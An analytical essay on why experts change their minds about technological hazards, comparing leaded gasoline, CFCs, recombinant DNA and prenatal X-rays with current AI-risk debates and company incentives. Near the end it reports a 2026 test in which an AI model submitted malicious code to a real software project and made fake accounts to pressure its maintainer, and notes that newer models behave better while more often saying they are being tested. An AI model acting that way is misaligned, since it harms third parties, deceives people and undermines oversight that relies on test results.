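A forecast may still be influenced by identity or money. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that there is "no realistic path" to AI killing everyone for at least three years. The post begins with an advertisement for jobs at Mechanize, the AI company that sponsored it, and a promise that the sponsorship does not affect his views. That may well be true, but a reader can't verify it from the post alone.

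Researchers also differ in what they consider cautious. Bengio recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative response was to play the possibility down, whereas Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Their shared profession can't explain the difference. AI researchers disagree in a similar way. Bengio wrote in 2026 that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", while Scott Aaronson might accept a risk as high as 2%.

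Memories of earlier hype may also make AI researchers sceptical. Funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after researchers had promised too much. One of Field's respondents compared a forecast of rapid progress to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of extrapolating from improvements in computer chips. Such scepticism is related to professional identity because it protects the field's reputation. But it should apply equally to promises, so a researcher who calls extinction science fiction while predicting that AI will soon cure every disease is inconsistent.

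Other scepticism may have little to do with what the sceptic believes. Yampolskiy uses a distinction from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks and wrote in 2018 about scepticism as a political tool. Intellectual scepticism aims at understanding, while politicized scepticism has some other motive. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio says that arguments for faster AI development often come from very rich people and corporate lobbyists with a financial interest in it. Politics may explain some public statements, but it is a poor explanation for the answers of Field's respondents, who were anonymous and had nobody to persuade.

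Baum also suggested that some people might reject evidence that machines will outperform them because such machines could threaten their self-worth. But this motive would apply to anyone who takes pride in being clever, and AI researchers are the people trying to build such machines.

### Who counts as an expert on AI risk?

Yampolskiy divides sceptics into several types, including people who have not read the literature, people who know only weak versions of the argument and people with a conflict of interest. He also includes the "wrong experts", AI researchers who do not specialize in safety, and compares them to a cement expert advising on where to put emergency exits. Field found that many AI experts did not know basic ideas in AI safety, which gives some support to this last category.

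Even so, Yampolskiy's typology comes from one side of the debate. Field reports that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. He defines sceptics as people who doubt the consensus of the AI safety community, but few people join that community unless they already think the risk is serious. His typology barely accounts for someone who knows the arguments, has nothing to gain and is still not convinced. He does concede that, because nobody can test future systems yet, doubts about them are more reasonable than doubts about existing ones.

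Yampolskiy also applies a double standard. He lists the complaint that AI safety researchers are "non-coders" as a biased objection to their work, but he makes much the same complaint when he calls other AI researchers the wrong experts. Both complaints are boundary-work, and both are partly right. In Field's survey, the safety researchers knew less than other respondents about difficult topics in machine learning.

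A similar dispute has begun between AI safety researchers and cybersecurity specialists. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, describes it as partly a clash over who gets to decide whether AI is safe.

### Careers that depend on the danger

If AI turned out to be easy to control, safety researchers would lose much of their funding and the main reason for their work. They therefore have a motive to discount reassuring evidence, just as developers have a motive to discount warnings. Field's survey can't show whether they do this, because we would expect safety researchers to be more worried than others even without such a bias.

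Career incentives may also discourage safety researchers from making some criticisms. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that money and status draw them towards the leading AI companies. The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has never directly paid for campaigns to pause AI. Young researchers want mentors at the companies, and Douglas has heard of some who apply for safety fellowships mainly as a quick route to a job there. If he is right, safety researchers may hurt their careers by calling a particular company reckless, even though saying that AI is dangerous can help them.

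Critics also suspect the motives of company leaders who warn about AI. Some say the warnings are advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Others say fear leads to rules that favour big companies. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

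When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he rejected the charge that warnings about AI risk are advertising. He said that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone and that "This is not a marketing stunt." *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his equity vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, publicly agreed with him and added that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which a company would be unlikely to advertise. Both men seem sincere, but this is weaker evidence about the executives who decide what a company says in public, and a sincere warning can also help sales.

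The charge about regulation is harder to judge because some critics accuse Anthropic of opposing it. Samin says the company lobbied against mandatory safety policies and mostly did not support SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. If so, it was not simply using its warnings to obtain regulation. Samin's explanation is that talking about safety helps the company recruit people who care about it. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 may mean that Anthropic has changed its mind about regulation, or that it prefers rules it has helped to design.

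### Warning and building at the same time

Many of the strongest warnings about AI come from its developers, which we wouldn't expect if professional identity simply made people defend their own work. By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed the July letter asking for tools to pace AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Nothing similar happened at the companies that made leaded gasoline or CFCs. The molecular biologists of 1974 are a closer comparison, but they stopped the experiments that worried them most, whereas most of the AI developers who have warned about AI have kept building it.

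One reason is that some people join AI companies because they are worried about AI. Coxon chose Anthropic mainly for its reputation for safety. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher concerned about AI risk, made a similar move in November 2025, when he left the charitable funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. These people did not have to abandon an earlier belief to say that AI is dangerous.

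Some AI researchers may see themselves as *safety-minded developers*, who build a dangerous technology because less careful people would otherwise build it first. They can admit the danger without losing self-respect, because the danger makes their job important. Admitting that their own company is making the danger worse would be much more uncomfortable. If their professional identity biases them, the bias should therefore show up in their views on the race between companies rather than in their estimates of extinction risk.

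Bengio challenged them on this point in his October 2026 letter, where he told people who truly prioritize safety to leave the leading companies. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He also said that each American company claims to be the only one that will use AI morally, which can't be true of all of them.

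Bengio has interests of his own. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, and he invited the people who left to join non-profit work like it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued against such demands in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that worried employees should quit and careful companies should stop even if their competitors do not. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) critical response, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. If the race continues, he would like the companies that care most about safety to be ahead, so that they can use their lead to make AI safe before releasing it. He thinks persuading them to stop would leave the race to less careful companies.

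In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) makes a narrower case for taking safety jobs at these companies. He argues that many talented engineers want the jobs, so if a worried person refuses one, it may go to someone equally able who does not care about extinction. He adds that an employee can influence decisions from inside, and that resigning later attracts more attention than never joining. He advises people to say publicly beforehand what would make them quit.

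Critics have attacked several steps in Alexander's argument:

- **Resignations.** Mowshowitz thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. Coxon's announcement received more than 115 million views.
- **Stopping alone.** Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says a company could stop work on more capable AI, move its staff to safety and products, and start again if its competitors did not stop. The careful people would then still be in the race.
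- **The lead.** CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, estimates that Anthropic would have a lead of less than a month, which would leave little time to make AI safe.
- **The good guys.** In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says that Alexander's plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans for winning the race. In both, people who think they are the good guys speed up in order to beat the bad guys.

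The argument was still going on in December. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander telling Buterin that he would prefer a pause that includes governments or, failing that, one among the most careful companies. Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one.

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how large a company's lead is or how easily it can replace a safety researcher. An employee who believes that staying is right may be correct, even if the belief is convenient.

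It is also unclear how much identity explains why safety-minded developers stay. Coxon told Time that many of his colleagues were resigned to the race and simply tried to make their own work as safe as possible, which sounds more like fatalism than pride. A better test would be to show safety staff at several companies the same plan, telling some that it came from their own company and others that it came from a competitor. If those who thought it was their own company's plan trusted it more, loyalty or identity would be a likely reason. None of the surveys of AI researchers has included this test.

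The same identity can also lead people to leave a company. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. Because his new job was also in AI safety, he could leave Anthropic without giving up his profession.

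## What came before experts changed their minds?

Fourteen years after the first warning about CFCs, DuPont announced that it would give them up. The molecular biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA withdrew it after about seven years, while the makers of leaded gasoline were still defending it in court after half a century. All these fields had proud experts, so pride alone can't explain why some changed their minds so much sooner than others. The order of events gives some clues, although whatever happened just before a change may not have caused it.

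### Three dates for each case

The table shows when experts first gave a warning, when an authoritative assessment first took the view that eventually prevailed, and when the main producers or practitioners conceded. For recombinant DNA, opinion moved towards seeing the technology as safer, so the biologists who had given the warning were the ones who conceded.

| Case | First warning | First assessment to take the eventual view | Concession | Years from warning to assessment | Years from warning to concession |
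|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | October 1922 | December 1973 (EPA) | None known; an appeals court upheld the EPA's rule in March 1976 | 51 | – |
| CFCs | June 1974 | September 1976 (National Academy of Sciences) | March 1988 (DuPont) | 2 | 14 |
| Prenatal X-rays | 1956 | No clear date; "widely accepted" by 2009 | No clear date | At most 53 | – |
| Recombinant DNA | June 1971 | June 1977 (Falmouth meeting) | Early 1978 (Berg) | 6 | 7 |
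| Strangelets | 1999 | 1999 (Brookhaven panel) | None needed, as the physicists never thought the collider dangerous | Under 1 | – |

Mirror bacteria and AI are missing because nobody knows which view of them will prevail.

Some of these dates are debatable. The Academy accepted in 1976 that CFCs would destroy ozone, but its later reports cut the estimated loss so far that many experts became less worried. If the change of mind is dated to the Ozone Trends Panel of March 1988 instead, the lag is 14 years rather than 2.

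The count of years for lead could also start later than 1922. Clark had little data that year, and Clair Patterson didn't publish good evidence that most of the lead in people's bodies was unnatural until 1965. The EPA issued its rule eight years later. So 43 of the 51 years passed before experts had this evidence to accept or resist. The industry bears some of the blame, since it paid for most of the research that might have found the evidence sooner. But the delay seems to have had more to do with who was doing the research than with how experts reacted to the findings.

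Prenatal X-rays are the opposite case. Stewart and MacMahon had published good evidence by 1962, yet agreement still took decades.

### Seven possible causes

Accounts of these cases suggest at least seven things that might lead experts to change their minds:

- Outside measurement: people outside the profession that developed the technology measured the hazard themselves.
- Direct observation: somebody observed the harm, or looked for it and found none, instead of relying on a model.
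- A substitute: there was a workable alternative to the technology or to its most dangerous form.
- Independent funding: the money for studying the hazard came from people with no stake in the technology.
- A mixed assessment: a formal panel included both people who developed or used the technology and people who studied its effects.
- Regulation or liability: there was a law, a ban or a lawsuit, or a serious threat of one.
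- Turnover: leading figures died, retired or left.

The next table shows whether each one came before or after expert opinion shifted. For CFCs, this means the shift in 1987 and 1988, because expert opinion had wavered until then.

| Possible cause | Leaded gasoline (1973) | CFCs (1987–88) | Prenatal X-rays (by 2009) | Recombinant DNA (1977–78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside measurement | Before | Before | Before | Before |
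| Direct observation | After | Before | Before | After |
| Substitute | Before | Before for spray cans, after for most other uses | Before | Before (weakened bacteria) |
| Independent funding | Before | Before | Before | Absent |
| Mixed assessment | Absent | Before | Unclear | Before |
| Regulation or liability | Before | Before | Unclear | Before |
| Turnover | Before, among officials | Absent | Unclear | Absent |

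Measurement by outsiders is the only factor that clearly came before experts changed their minds in all four cases. It plausibly helped because people who had not built their careers on a technology had less to lose by finding a problem with it. Outsiders can also correct exaggerated fear as well as complacency. With recombinant DNA, specialists in gut infections helped reassure the molecular biologists. But outside measurement did not bring quick agreement about X-rays.

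Regulation came before experts changed their minds in three cases, but it did not always encourage them to acknowledge a risk. The threat of laws against CFCs gave DuPont a reason to acknowledge the danger, while the 1977 bills in Congress gave biologists a reason to say that recombinant DNA was safe.

These four cases can't prove that any of the seven caused a shift. If each had an even chance of coming before the shift in each case, the chance that a particular one did so in all four would be 1 in 16, but the chance that at least one of the seven did would be about 36%. Long delays also make the table look more impressive than it is, because almost any of the seven could happen in 51 years without causing the shift.

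Hindsight is a bigger problem, because anyone filling in the table already knows which measurements turned out to matter. If someone had scored leaded gasoline in January 1926, at least four of the seven items would have been present. The Surgeon General's committee had made outside measurements with public money, some governments had banned sales, and the companies knew of alternatives. Yet officials were reassured for the next four decades. The physicists at Brookhaven had almost none of the seven in 1999 and were almost certainly right to dismiss the risk.

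A better test would take a long list of old controversies, such as the one Mazur followed up, and score each as it stood five years after the first warning. The scorers should not know how the controversies ended, and the list should include warnings that experts never accepted.

### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

The table offers little support for turnover, probably the most famous explanation for changes in scientific opinion. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, rather than being convinced, and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". People usually shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time".

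In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's idea on British scientists' acceptance of evolution. According to Hektoen International, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists in the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Among those who accepted evolution by 1869, age had little to do with how quickly they did so. The few who had still not accepted it were almost ten years older on average, so Planck was partly right about the last opponents.

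Geologists' acceptance of plate tectonics fits Planck's remark even less well. Messeri's 1988 study of 96 North American earth scientists found that those who accepted the idea of moving continents by 1963, when most colleagues still rejected it, had been working 19 years longer on average than those who did not. Younger scientists were quicker to accept it only after strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, suggest that older scholars could risk holding unorthodox views because their jobs were more secure. If so, senior scientists with little left to gain from their colleagues' approval may be best placed to support an unpopular warning.

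Mercier (2014), in *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, argues that Planck was wrong and that scientists change their minds quickly when the arguments are good. For example, astronomers were slow to accept that the Earth moves around the Sun because Copernicus's model at first explained the data little better than its rivals. It gained supporters quickly once Kepler and Galileo had dealt with its main problems. Slow acceptance may therefore be reasonable. But Mercier's examples are all theories that were eventually accepted, so they exclude any correct idea that scientists successfully suppressed.

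The best evidence for Planck's claim is in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), which examines what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies. Its sample of 12,935 elite life scientists made up about 5% of the profession in the United States. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

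An algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts identified 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent papers. The researchers matched them with 31,142 similar subfields around stars who had not died, then compared how much the two groups changed, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that outsiders publish 10 papers a year in each kind of subfield. After the star's death, the number falls to 8.7 in the star's subfield and to 8 in the matched one, as interest in both topics fades. The death would then have raised outsiders' output by about 9%, because 8.7 is about 9% more than 8, even though their output fell overall.

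The actual results were close to this example. After a star died, people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. The star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer. Total output rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom half hardly changed.

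Most of the outsiders came from other subfields and had not been the star's direct competitors. Azoulay and colleagues think they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited half of the stars, but by only 4% after the deaths of the rest, which is not distinguishable from no effect. Their output also showed no detectable increase when an eminent star's collaborators had sat on grant panels. The stars' own control of money or journals doesn't seem to have kept outsiders away, since only three of the 452 had sat on government grant panels in their last five years and another three had edited journals.

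So leading scientists can keep people and ideas out of a field by their presence alone. But Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants, not beliefs, and they point out that the newcomers' work did not necessarily contradict what scientists in the field already thought. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, because they wrote less about their previous subjects.

Studies of larger groups find that older scientists rely more on older ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, describes a study of 12.5 million scientists in which the average age of the papers a researcher cited rose by about one month with each year of the researcher's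 life, or three years over a 36-year career. Older researchers also seemed to push younger colleagues to cite older work, including when reviewing their papers. But three years is a modest difference, and citing older papers does not necessarily mean rejecting newer work.

### Why hazards may be different

A young biologist may gain a reputation by bringing a new idea to a field whose leading scientist has died. But newcomers may be no more willing than their elders to accept a hazard, because a young chemist who finds that the industry's main product is harmful may lose a job. For example, young American chemists mostly stayed away from Rowland's laboratory, even though research on CFCs and ozone was new and important.

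Companies can also choose successors who agree with the people they replace. By the early 1970s, others could advance Kehoe's views without him, and a du Pont scientist with similar opinions wrote part of the National Research Council's report on lead. Azoulay and colleagues could not identify scientists who worked for companies, and they leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research.

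Finally, a government can act on a hazard without waiting for the leading experts to agree or die, so turnover among officials may matter more than turnover among scientists. Hanson and Bridbord recall that many Public Health Service officials retired before or soon after they moved to the new EPA, which replaced them with younger people. Hanson had just left graduate school when he joined in 1971, and Bridbord had only recently completed his medical internship. Colleagues mostly left them alone because few expected them to succeed. The two men think it helped that they were too young to know that regulating lead in gasoline was "impossible".

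Their story is plausible, but it comes from two people describing their own success. The new agency also had new legal powers and better evidence, so their youth may have made little difference.

### Changing a belief or making it cheaper

Some events change the evidence, while others only make a conclusion easier to accept. For example, a company can more easily admit that its product is harmful if it has something else to sell. One way to distinguish these effects is to look at who changed their mind. Better evidence should persuade people with no stake in the product, whereas a substitute should mainly affect people who make or use it.

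Cars with catalytic converters needed gasoline with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, while leaded gasoline contained up to 4 grams. Most of the lead would therefore eventually disappear from gasoline, whether or not it harmed children. This made it easier for car makers, refiners and officials to accept the evidence of harm.

Hanson and Bridbord report that opponents used the converters as an argument against the health rule, saying that lead would decline without it. A lower cost was apparently not enough to make resistance fade. The health department's leaders were still sceptical, even though the department made no gasoline. Converters reduced the use of lead but did not persuade these people that it was dangerous.

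The EPA also reached its conclusion when acting on it seemed especially expensive. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 had left drivers waiting in long lines for gasoline, and critics said that removing lead would use more oil. The EPA acted when it did because an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued to make it decide. On 28 October 1973 the court gave the agency 30 days, and the EPA issued its rule on 6 December.

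Evidence about children seems to have done more to change scientists' beliefs. The EPA had published seven questions for scientists and other agencies, including "How much of a hazard is dust-fall lead for children?" The replies helped shift its staff's attention from lead in the air to lead in dirt and dust. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control then studied people near a smelter in El Paso, Texas, and linked lead in soil and household dust to lead in children's blood. According to Hanson and Bridbord, doctors came to appreciate the danger more fully only when results like these appeared in leading medical journals.

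The case of CFCs also suggests that having a possible substitute was not enough to change minds. DuPont knew of some substitutes in the early 1980s, but it stopped working on them instead of conceding the danger of CFCs. Atmospheric scientists who did not sell CFCs accepted the danger after the Antarctic flights of 1987, and DuPont conceded about six months later.

The economic interests that Maxwell and Briscoe emphasize explain DuPont's actions well, but the atmospheric scientists had no such interests and changed their minds anyway. The best reading is that evidence changed beliefs about CFCs, and the prospect of selling substitutes led people to act on those beliefs sooner. Methyl bromide fits this too, since American growers who had no replacement they liked kept using it after governments had accepted the danger.

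People may also change their behavior before they change their minds. British doctors, for example, cut back on prenatal X-rays while they still doubted the link with cancer.

### AI in December 2026

By December 2026, outsiders had begun to measure the behaviour of advanced AI from inside the companies that develop it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from the non-profit METR would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information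 and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are far better than the 1924 contract that gave the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation a veto over the Bureau of Mines' findings on leaded gasoline. They should also make it harder for any company to become the only source of data, as Kehoe's laboratory nearly did. But the evaluators mostly belong to the same profession as the people they evaluate, and some have worked for the same companies. OpenAI's evaluators each work within a scope the company has agreed to. The evaluators are independent of the companies in important ways, but they are not outsiders to the field as Patterson was to toxicology.

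The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so its funding does not depend on AI companies. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

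This is a direct observation of a machine deceiving people to pursue a goal, as worried researchers had predicted. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, and the model was nowhere near taking control of anything. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour might not continue when they think nobody is testing them.

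In 1987, flights over Antarctica found chlorine monoxide in August but severe ozone loss only in September. The incident with Claude is roughly comparable to the August measurement, because it revealed a possible cause of the feared harm without the harm itself. There may be no safe equivalent of the September measurement for AI, because people could not prevent a permanent loss of human control after observing it. Researchers will probably have to judge from partial signs, which leave more room for honest disagreement and motivated reasoning.

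Turnover in AI has come more from growth than from deaths or retirements. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers through the rise of deep learning after 2012. Those who were already successful, or belonged to established teams, were slower to adopt the new methods. This created openings for lower-status researchers without anyone having to leave. The study didn't cover views about danger, so it doesn't show whether the most successful deep learning researchers would be slow to accept a warning about their own work.

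The field's growth also makes it hard to tell whether AI researchers have changed their minds. Suppose 10 of a field's 100 members are worried about extinction. Ten years later, 20 of the original members are worried and 200 people have joined, half of them worried. The share of worried researchers has risen from 10% to 40%, although only 10 people have changed their minds. Sobchuk and Beheim separated these effects in a study of 23,162 works of fiction by 6,177 authors. Changes in the topics of fiction came more from authors entering and leaving than from authors changing their interests, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. Surveying the same AI researchers repeatedly could show whether changes in the field's views on risk also come more from people entering and leaving than from people changing their minds.

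No formal assessment has settled how likely a loss of control is, and the laws Dario Amodei had outlined in November were still only a proposal. There was also no agreed substitute for the systems that worried people. Yoshua Bengio's LawZero was trying to build safer AI, but the leading companies had not adopted its approach in place of their own. Slowing AI development would reduce the risk if the worried researchers are right, but it would also delay the benefits, so it is not a substitute in the way new refrigerants were.

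For DuPont, accepting the evidence on CFCs meant giving up the product. The heads of the leading AI companies, however, have publicly accepted that extinction is a serious risk and kept building AI. Accepting the risk has done them little harm so far, but stopping would be very expensive. If CFCs are any guide, a workable substitute would change AI companies' behavior more than their researchers' beliefs.
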